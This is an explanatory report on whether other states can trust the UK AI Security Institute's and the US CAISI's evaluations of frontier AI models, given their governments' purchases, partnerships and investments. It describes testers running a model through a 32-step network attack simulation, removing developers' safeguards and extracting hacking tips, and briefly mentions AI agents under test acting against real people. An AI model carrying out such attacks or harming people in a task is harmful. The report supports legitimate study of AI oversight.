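# Governments as customers, investors and partners of the AI firms their institutes test

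## Who tests advanced AI models, and what other states assume about the results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, mainly hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily give both bodies access to their models. Most other governments cannot run comparable tests, and some use published results when advising their banks and utilities.

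The British and American governments also buy models from the developers, sign partnership agreements with them, and hold or consider holding shares in AI companies. A state that cannot repeat the tests therefore has to decide whether to treat the results as impartial, meaning that the tests' design, outcome and publication do not depend on who gains or loses by them.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one from April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from general release for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI's staff built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimated would take a human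 20 hours. They directed the model to attack the network ten times, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos finished the attack three times and completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network behind those figures had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI's staff therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but said they could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score. It failed a separate simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part,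 so its skill with industrial systems is unknown. The testers chose the network, the token limit and the number of attempts, and readers abroad know only what the testers publish about those choices.

### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that AISI has £360 million in government funding and about 100 employees, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two sums are not strictly comparable because the period for the British funding is not stated, but the British sum is much larger even if it covers several years.

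AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They report such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault, but AISI has no regulatory power to make it do so. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, explained that AISI intended its evaluations as early warnings rather than verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide whether to release their models.

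CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This section calls it CAISI, the name on most of its published work. Its remit covers unclassified evaluations of national security risks, comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries, and searches for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so foreign governments that read its results are reading the work of a body tasked with influencing their own rules.

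Both institutes publish some of their findings. The AI Security Institute lists evaluations of named models, research papers and free testing software. It has also reported embarrassing incidents of its own, including one in 2026 in which AI agents being tested acted against real people and organisations. In the US, NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they issued a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

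According to The Star, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders may learn little about tests of unreleased models except that they took place.

### Testing by permission

CAISI works through agreements with developers. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The newer ones, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026 and appear in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI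 as "voluntary collaborations".

The permission matters because it gives testers pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before the public can use it, and a version of the model with its protections reduced or removed. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester who uses the public version cannot easily separate the model's ability from the filter's effect. NIST says that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose protections have been reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute can switch off developers' cyber filters as a "trusted testing partner", but its researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models.

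Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define a model, and anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. A third country could therefore in principle check the British and American results on open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It cannot do this for the strongest closed models, which come from American companies. Outside states thus depend most on AISI and CAISI for judgements of the companies with which the British and American governments do business.

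### Why most states cannot repeat the tests

Access is the most obvious obstacle. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

A government also needs staff and computing power to test models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below its most senior ranks up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Testing one model on one simulation can take as many as a billion tokens, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A government could save money by lowering the cap on computing, but AISI has found that the cap changes how capable a model appears, so the cheaper test would tend to understate the danger.

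Some tests also require secret information. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon, testers have to know what that person lacks. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for AISI, argued that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". Few governments hold much of that knowledge, and those that do rarely share it.

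States with an institute still face these obstacles. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have institutes, but Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the British institute the only well-resourced one.

### What reliance looks like

Singapore offers the clearest documented case. On 5 May 2026 its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," the minister said. The government was judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major developers, and was working with partners who had access. Based on that judgement, Singapore's cyber security agency was to write the same day to the boards of all owners of critical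 infrastructure, asking them to review their defences.

The minister did not say whose evaluations the government had read. AISI's evaluation and Anthropic's own account were both public by then. The minister also told parliament that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos. At about the same time, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. The minister was probably drawing on AISI's findings, but this is undocumented.

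Smaller states have relied on information from the developer. Ireland's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* describes the model as "currently unavailable for independent testing" and says that officials have reviewed the published technical material. It also tells the public that defenders have the advantage for now. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, bases its description of Mythos on Anthropic's report and cites no government test. For such states, the realistic alternative to a British or American evaluation is often the company's own account, which weakens any case for ignoring the institutes because of their governments' ties to AI firms.

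When officials cite AISI, they tend to treat its independence as settled. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, says that AISI "independently confirmed" Mythos as the first model to complete the 32-step attack. Its summary of the case omits the three-in-ten success rate and the absence of defenders. The note also warns that the uneven spread of advanced defences could leave poorer economies disproportionately exposed. Those economies are also the least able to test models themselves. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, included AISI's evaluation among the related links in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, its notice to the financial sector. British ministers encourage this view of AISI at home. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government credited AISI with giving it an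 "independently verified, robust assessment" of what current models can do.

Formal reliance would mean a rule or treaty under which one state accepts another's test results as its own. The memorandum of understanding that Australia and the United Kingdom signed on 25 May 2026 falls well short of that. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and good testing practice, conduct joint research, and support an international network of government testing bodies. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds shared research findings and possible staff exchanges. Neither government's account contains a promise to accept the other's results, or any condition on how the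 other keeps its testing impartial.

Australia is also building some capacity of its own. Its AI Safety Institute has in-house specialists, takes part in joint international tests and has memoranda with leading developers. Australia can therefore question British findings more easily than Ireland or New Zealand could.

Formal reliance thus appears to be rare. Other states tend to read and cite the results and assume they are impartial. No document states this assumption, so none sets out what would have to be true for it to hold.

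### Conflict of interest, bias and impartiality

Discussions of conflicts of interest usually start with a definition by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, from a 1993 article on financial conflicts in medicine. Thompson defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest, such as a doctor's wish to earn money or a government's wish for good software, need not be improper. It becomes a problem when it carries too much weight in a judgement that should rest on other grounds.

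On this definition, a conflict of interest arises from the circumstances, whether or not they have biased anyone's judgement. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale ended that conflict without anyone having to establish whether the shares would have influenced a decision.

Thompson considered a conflict of interest more serious the more likely it was to influence judgement and the greater the harm if it did. A state relying on another's test results can often estimate both from outside, because contracts and shareholdings leave public evidence. Bias in a particular result is much harder to detect without repeating the test. The state therefore has to infer the risk of bias from the conflict, which does not by itself prove that any result is wrong.

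The same principle applies to testing laboratories in other fields. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to safeguard its impartiality and not let commercial, financial or other pressure compromise it. The laboratory must keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including any that arise from relationships such as those based on ownership, finances or contracts, and must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises each one. An outside accreditation body checks compliance, which gives distant customers some reason to trust tests they cannot repeat.

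Neither institute appears to hold this accreditation. NIST, which runs a programme that accredits other laboratories, mentions none in its description of the American centre, and the AI Security Institute announces none in its published updates. This does not prove that their work is poor, because the standard suits measurements with settled methods, and AI evaluation has few of those so far. But a state that relies on their results lacks one assurance it would expect from a laboratory testing toys or drinking water.

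The relationships that could threaten an institute's impartiality are mainly those between its government and AI developers. As customers, governments buy models, including for defence and intelligence, so an adverse finding may reflect badly on a product they already use. CAISI itself has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. As partners, governments sign agreements with developers whose cooperation the testers also need. As investors, they hold or consider holding shares whose value could change with a test result.

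## How a government's interest could change a test result

A government that wants a particular test result can get it without falsifying a score, because every evaluation involves choices that competent testers could make differently. The government's interest can influence those choices without anyone lying or even noticing. The result may then understate or overstate a model's danger. The government may also withhold the result.

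The likely distortion depends on the government's tie to the developer. A government that buys from a developer, or owns part of it, has reasons to prefer lenient results on that developer's models, or no results at all. It may prefer harsh results on foreign competitors' models.

### Before the test

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes in detail how AISI plans and runs its tests. The testers first choose models, focusing on those likely to match or beat the best existing systems. They take the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and they concede that this approach could miss other risky models. An institute could be lenient at this stage by skipping a domestic company's model, or by testing an early version and never testing the one that customers use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key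 Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting tested, because a change in either can change the risk. An institute could also be harsh by testing a rival country's models more often than its own country's. Outsiders can find gaps by comparing the published evaluations with the models on the market, but they cannot tell whether a missing model was never tested or its result was never published.

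A government's interest could also affect which risks its institute tests for. In 2024 AISI concentrated on misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, models acting on their own, and the strength of developers' protections. It picked these areas for their potential harm and for what government expertise could add. A government whose army uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence might be slow to commission a public test of how often such summaries are wrong. It might also add a test that only foreign models are likely to fail. Outsiders can see such choices if the institute lists what it tested, but an omission proves little because there are usually respectable reasons for any list. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, partly to calm fears that evaluators will impose their own ideology. With a government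 institute, this would leave a conflict of interest, since the state that sets the priorities is also the customer.

The testers also need a threshold, the level of ability at which a result counts as adverse. AISI says it aims to define in advance which scores would cross each threshold, but it had not yet achieved this in 2024. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can place it just above a favoured model's score or just below a rival's. An outsider could detect this only if the institute had published the threshold before the test and the scores after it.

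### How hard the testers look

A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed with better instructions, extra software tools, further training or more tries. Testers call drawing out this hidden ability "elicitation". AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most a determined attacker could get from a model. A test score is therefore closer to a lower limit on a model's ability than to an exact measure of it, and the score rises as testers put more effort into elicitation.

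AISI's pilot scheme rationed testing effort in tiers. Automated tests came first and took a few days, but their accuracy was low. If they turned up something concerning or surprising, staff spent one or two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model's protections. A serious finding there led to several weeks of expert probing and sometimes to experiments with human volunteers. The scheme makes sense for a small staff facing a release date, but if staff read the automated results too leniently, the search can end there and the institute can truthfully report that it found nothing alarming. AISI lists how often the quicker tests miss real dangers as an open scientific question.

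Unequal effort can also distort comparisons. If experts spend weeks attacking a foreign model but a domestic one gets only a few days of automated tests, the foreign model will look more dangerous. When the comparison is about quality, a cursory test of the foreign model makes it look weak.

Outsiders can detect little of this unless the report states how hard the testers tried, as AISI's evaluation of Mythos did. The success rate alone would not have shown their effort.

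AISI has one internal defence, which it calls preregistration. Before receiving a model, staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the kind of headline statements they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review the plan. This makes it harder to move a threshold or soften a headline later. The plan does not cover the final prompts and tool settings, where testers have the most freedom because they have to adapt them to each model. In its account, AISI does not mention publishing the plans.

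Medical research has had the same problem. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that findings are less likely to be true in fields with more flexible designs, definitions and outcomes, and in fields with greater financial and other interests. Government testing of AI has similar flexibility, and governments' ties to AI firms give them an interest in the results.

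### From scores to a published report

After a test, AI models grade many of the open-ended answers using marking schemes written by experts, and the testers calibrate these graders against human ones. Someone then has to decide what the scores mean. If a model completely takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, the result could support the conclusion that it can seize a company's systems, or that it usually fails. An outsider would need the transcripts to judge the grading. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript, but a foreign government can use it on a British test only if it gets the transcript.

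Wording is the easiest stage to check because a reader can compare the summary with the numbers in the same document, but few readers do. "We found no evidence of serious risk" and "we could not rule out serious risk" can describe the same inconclusive test, and a busy ministry abroad will probably act on whichever sentence it reads first. People also drop qualifications without any influence from an interested government, as the IMF's staff did when they summarised the Mythos evaluation.

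A government could most easily hide its influence when deciding which results to publish. The AI Security Institute does not release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material, and techUK explained in 2024 that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. These are good reasons, since instructions for defeating a model's protections should not be on a public website. But a government could give the same reasons for withholding a result that was merely awkward, and nobody outside could tell the difference. It could also delay an adverse finding until after it had signed a contract. However, the government may not be responsible when a result goes unpublished, since Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what outside evaluators may release.

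Institutes follow up on test results mostly in private. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with AI companies and national security partners. A lenient institute could accept a partial fix or never test the fixed model. If a foreign developer fixed a fault, a severe institute could leave its adverse report unrevised. Outsiders can at least see that no second report has appeared.

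### Five threats to independence

Accountants have long had to judge whether a relationship might keep them from giving an honest opinion. The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) and used in more than 130 jurisdictions, sorts these dangers into five types of threat. The *International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance* apply the same five to people who check companies' environmental and social reporting. Neither set of standards binds AISI or CAISI, but the five categories help separate the ways each tie might affect a test result.

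**Self-interest** is the threat that a financial or other interest will improperly influence a judgement. Shareholdings are the clearest example, because an adverse finding could lower the value of the government's stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the AI company they audit. A tester employed by a shareholding state may own no shares and have an interest only through their employer. Purchases create a similar threat, because a department that relies on a model would have to pay to replace it.

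**Self-review** is the threat that people will not properly judge their own or their colleagues' earlier work. It arises when a government buys a model on the strength of its institute's evaluation, because a later adverse finding would suggest that the evaluation had missed something. CAISI's agreement to support federal purchasing puts it in this position. The threat also arises when testers help a developer strengthen its protections and then test the result. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cautioned that one organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. However, AISI counts improving developers' systems among the main benefits of its testing, and much of the practical good it does comes from combining testing with this help.

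**Advocacy** means promoting a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers. Partnership agreements can create this threat, as can support for a national champion, a company the government backs as its country's leader in an industry. The code lets accountants promote their employer's legitimate goals as long as they say nothing false or misleading, so a minister's enthusiasm for a developer is not a threat in itself, but it becomes one when the same organisation has to both promote and test the developer. CAISI's duty to argue against foreign regulation of American technology comes close to this.

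**Familiarity** is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the tester too sympathetic or too accepting. Voluntary access produces such relationships, and a partnership agreement prolongs them. AISI recruits from technology companies, and it considers regular technical discussions with a developer's staff, before and during a test, necessary for good results. A tester who avoided close contact with the developer would probably run worse tests.

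**Intimidation** is pressure that deters someone from acting objectively, such as the threat of dismissal over a disagreement. A developer can threaten to withdraw access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A government institute is less vulnerable to legal threats, but AISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model. Ministers can also put pressure on an institute because they control budgets and appointments, and a defence ministry that depends on a model may have more influence over them than a small testing team has. Government purchases can also reduce the threat of losing access, since a large customer could make access for testers a condition of the contract.

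IESBA's categories suit a private firm better than a government office. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists seven threats in its standards for government auditors. Those missing from IESBA's code include a bias threat, which comes from political or ideological convictions, and a structural threat, which comes from the auditor's place within government. One remedy GAO accepts is to put the auditor in a different branch of government from the body it audits. AISI and CAISI are in the executive branch, as are the departments that buy the models.

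GAO's rules might not cover this arrangement. When an agency examines a contractor's work on behalf of a department, the rule requires the examiners to be independent of the contractor but not of the department. An institute could meet that requirement even if its government was a satisfied customer of the firm it tests. Kalkar and colleagues list political conflicts among the problems that need further research, and these are harder to resolve than shareholdings, which an auditor can sell.

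The accountants' code distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if no improper influence affects the conclusion. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's judgement was compromised. A state that relies on an institute's test results cannot observe the testers' independence of mind, so it can judge only their independence in appearance.

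### What bias does to the odds

A reader can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far a suspected bias should lower their confidence in a report. Doctors use the same reasoning to interpret diagnostic tests, and Ioannidis added a term for bias.

In this example, 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before any test. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures and the bias rates below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AISI or CAISI.

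An honest tester gives adverse reports on 340 models, of which 270 (79%) are dangerous, and clean reports on 660, of which 30 (4.5%) are dangerous.

Now suppose that the tester turns 30% of its adverse findings into clean reports. That moves 81 dangerous models and 21 safe ones into the clean group, which then holds 762 models, 111 of them dangerous. The chance of danger after a clean report is now 14.6%, more than three times what it was. In general:

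P(dangerous | clean report) = p[(1 − s) + bs] ÷ { p[(1 − s) + bs] + (1 − p)[(1 − f) + bf] }

Here p is the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of adverse findings that the tester turns into clean reports. With p = 0.3, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives 0.111 ÷ 0.762, or 14.6%. With b = 0, it gives the honest tester's 4.5%.

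Leniency makes reassuring reports less reliable, but the adverse reports that remain are as reliable as before. There are fewer of them, 189 on dangerous models and 49 on safe ones, and 79% (189 of 238) are still correct. The percentage stays the same because leniency removes the same share of true and false alarms.

Severity has the opposite effect, making adverse reports less reliable. If a tester hostile to a rival's model turns 20% of clean results into adverse ones, 6 dangerous models and 126 safe ones join the adverse group. Of the 472 models now in that group, 276 are dangerous, so a model with an adverse report has only a 58% chance of being dangerous. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous stays at 4.5%.

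Suppose that the institute keeps half of all its results secret whatever they show, and also withholds 30% of the adverse results in the other half. The routine secrecy covers 500 models, 150 of them dangerous. The selective secrecy adds 51, of which 40.5 are dangerous on average. A model whose result is withheld therefore has a 35% chance of being dangerous (190.5 ÷ 551), only slightly above the reader's initial estimate of 30%.

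| Tester's behaviour | Chance of danger after a clean report | After an adverse report | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, publishes everything | 4.5% | 79% | no silence |
| Turns 30% of adverse findings into clean reports | 14.6% | 79% | no silence |
| Turns 20% of clean results into adverse reports | 4.5% | 58% | no silence |
| Keeps half of all results secret and withholds 30% of the remaining adverse ones | 4.5% | 79% | 35% |

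Readers learn so little from silence because they can't tell routine secrecy from the deliberate burying of adverse findings. If the institute published everything except the adverse findings it chose to bury, the figure after silence would be 79%, and burying them would not fool an alert reader. With routine secrecy of 10%, the figure would be 54%. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) examine the same pattern in company reporting, where managers can withhold bad news because investors are unsure whether there is any news. The calculation also assumes that readers know which models the institute has tested. If they don't, they learn even less from silence.

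A state relying on the test will not know the bias rate, but it can estimate it. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the tester has a 30% bias rate, and that the tester is otherwise honest, the average rate is 6% and a clean report leaves a 6.8% chance of danger. Even if the tester certainly has the 30% bias rate, its clean report cuts the chance of danger from 30% to 14.6%. A biased test may therefore be well worth reading if the alternative is no test, but a state deciding whether to connect a model to its power grid may care a great deal about the difference between 4.5% and 14.6%.

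### Findings against the tester's own interest

In this example, the chance of danger after a warning stays at exactly 79% only because the lenient tester buries adverse findings at random. A real tester would probably be more selective, and might bury the doubtful findings because they are the easiest to explain away. Suppose that the 102 buried findings concern 52 dangerous models and 50 safe ones. The remaining warnings then cover 218 dangerous models and 20 safe ones, so a warning means a 92% chance of danger. A warning from this tester is stronger evidence of danger than one from a neutral tester, because this tester issues warnings only when the evidence is strong.

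The political scientist Randall Calvert made a similar argument about advisers in 1985. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied it to foreign policy, arguing that when an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not convey.

Voters seem to discount endorsements they expect. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) used data on what people read and how they meant to vote to study newspaper endorsements before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They estimated how likely each paper was to back each candidate. According to Brown University (2011), the New York Times's predictable endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore, which had a predicted chance of only 35%, won over about 3%. These effects are small, and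 they don't show that the surprising endorsements were wiser. Officials who read test reports could discount expected praise in the same way.

The argument weakens if a government suppresses the findings that matter most. If our lenient tester suppressed 30% of its correct warnings and none of its false alarms, an adverse report would have a 73% chance of being correct. That is lower than for an honest tester, but the report would still be a serious warning.

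A tester's interest is also easy to misjudge. A report that a model is very good at hacking sounds bad for the developer, but it may help the developer sell the model to armies and intelligence agencies. Alarming findings can also help an institute win funding. A finding that a developer's protections are weak, or that a model already in government use is unreliable, is more clearly against the government's interest, so it deserves more of the extra trust given to findings that go against a tester's interest. For the same reason, agreement between two institutes is weaker evidence when both governments buy from the same developer than when their interests differ.

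### Why biased advice becomes vague

When a reader adjusts reports for bias, an adviser who expects the adjustment may change the report in turn. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact and a listener who does not know it but makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the adviser never reports the fact precisely, only which of several ranges it falls in. Under certain assumptions, the most detailed exchange that can last becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

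Their paper works through a numerical example that is easy to adapt to a lenient tester. Danger ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The listener wants precautions that exactly match the danger, while the tester wants them slightly lower. If the gap between the two is 0.05, the tester can credibly send at most three messages, meaning roughly "below 0.53", "between 0.53 and 0.87" and "above 0.87". If the gap is 0.1, the tester can credibly send only two, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". If the gap is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from the tester.

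More precise messages fail because the tester would always be tempted to understate the danger, and the listener, knowing this, would stop believing them. With the broad ranges, a tester who finds the danger exactly on the border between two ranges gains nothing by reporting the lower one, because precautions would then fall as far below the level the tester wants as they would rise above it if the tester reported the higher one. The lowest range is always the widest, so "low danger" is the vaguest message a lenient tester can send, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

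Test reports fit this model only in part. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, lying carries no penalty and nobody can check what is said. But a developer, a partner institute or a leaker could expose a false score, and outsiders can repeat tests of open-weight models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts this approach with an older one in which people can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Publishing test results seems closer to the older approach, so withheld results are a more realistic worry than invented ones. The wording and interpretation of results are closer to cheap talk.

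The model also assumes that the adviser already knows the truth. But an institute decides how hard to look for it, and may never learn what it would rather not know. People within an institute can also want different things. Its researchers, for example, may take professional pride in finding flaws in an AI system that their own ministers have just bought.

The assumption that least fits a state that relies on another government's tests is that the listener knows how far the adviser's interests differ from its own. Singapore or Ireland, for example, would have to estimate this difference from what the British and American governments disclose about their purchases, agreements and shareholdings.

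## Defence and intelligence purchases from AI developers

Most of what the American government discloses about its defence purchases from AI developers concerns the maximum value of contracts. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build AI into the department's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought against the department.

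A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and the Pentagon does not have to spend any of it. When it signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it set aside about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. Reporting the four ceilings' total of $800 million as sales therefore overstates what is known. Some sales may also fall outside the ceilings, because American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and defence contractors sell the government products that include Claude.

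Civilian agencies pay almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the purchasing agency that CAISI supports with evaluations, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The developers earn no meaningful revenue at these prices, but officials get access to their models, and losing that access can cost an agency far more than it paid. When the Department of Health and Human Services was dropping Claude in March 2026, it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

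On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreements cover networks that handle secret data as well as the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay them, if anything. Four days later CAISI signed its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the government became their tester just after expanding its role as their customer.

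The Pentagon said it wanted to use many suppliers to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks*. In the same announcement, it called the companies "strategic partners" and said that American leadership in AI depended on "a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". A buyer that believes this has an interest in its suppliers' financial health as well as the quality of their products.

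In June 2026, President Trump ordered "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Officials who have to build a partnership with a developer have a reason to avoid a public quarrel over a test result, even if their own office buys nothing. The order could also help testers, because developers tend to share more technical information with agencies they work with closely. Its effect on impartiality depends on whether the officials responsible for the partnerships have any say over what the testers publish.

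British defence purchases are harder to trace to particular models. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for secure cloud computing. The contract is mainly for infrastructure, but the money goes to the same group as Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. At the end of 2025 the ministry also signed a contract worth about £240 million with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir does not build frontier models, but the Pentagon used Claude on its classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven software. A government can therefore depend on a developer through a contract that does not name that developer, and a relying state looking for British ties would also have to ask about subcontractors.

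### What the sales are worth

If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the maximum value of its award evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter. That sum was noticeable when the Pentagon made the award but is now trivial because Anthropic has grown so much. Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 and a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter of 2026. According to Sacra, a research company, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times the $9.863 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure, or about $17 billion.

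| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | $25 million as a share of it | Days of revenue needed to equal $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | $787 million | 3.2% | 23 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 0.5% | 4 |
| Second, 2026 | over $11.5 billion | 0.2% | under 2 |
| Third, 2026 | about $17 billion | 0.15% | about 1 |

The later rows are hypothetical, because the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026. They also leave out sales through contractors and any classified purchases. Even at ten times the award, those sales would have been less than 2% of third-quarter revenue. The same ceiling matters even less for Google, whose parent company is much larger.

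The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic far more by driving away its other customers. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also described the danger to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before first selling shares to the public. The company warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

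A developer therefore has good reason to keep the government content even when the government pays it little. But the conflict of interest that matters to a relying state is the government's. Contract size is a poor measure of that conflict, because a government can find it very hard to give up a cheap model that thousands of its analysts use every day.

### What a buyer wants from a test

A buyer suffers from a product's faults, so it has good reason to look for them. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with established baselines and human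 answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work. A government that bought nothing would have less reason to run these tests, and some of what a government learns as a buyer may reach its testing institute.

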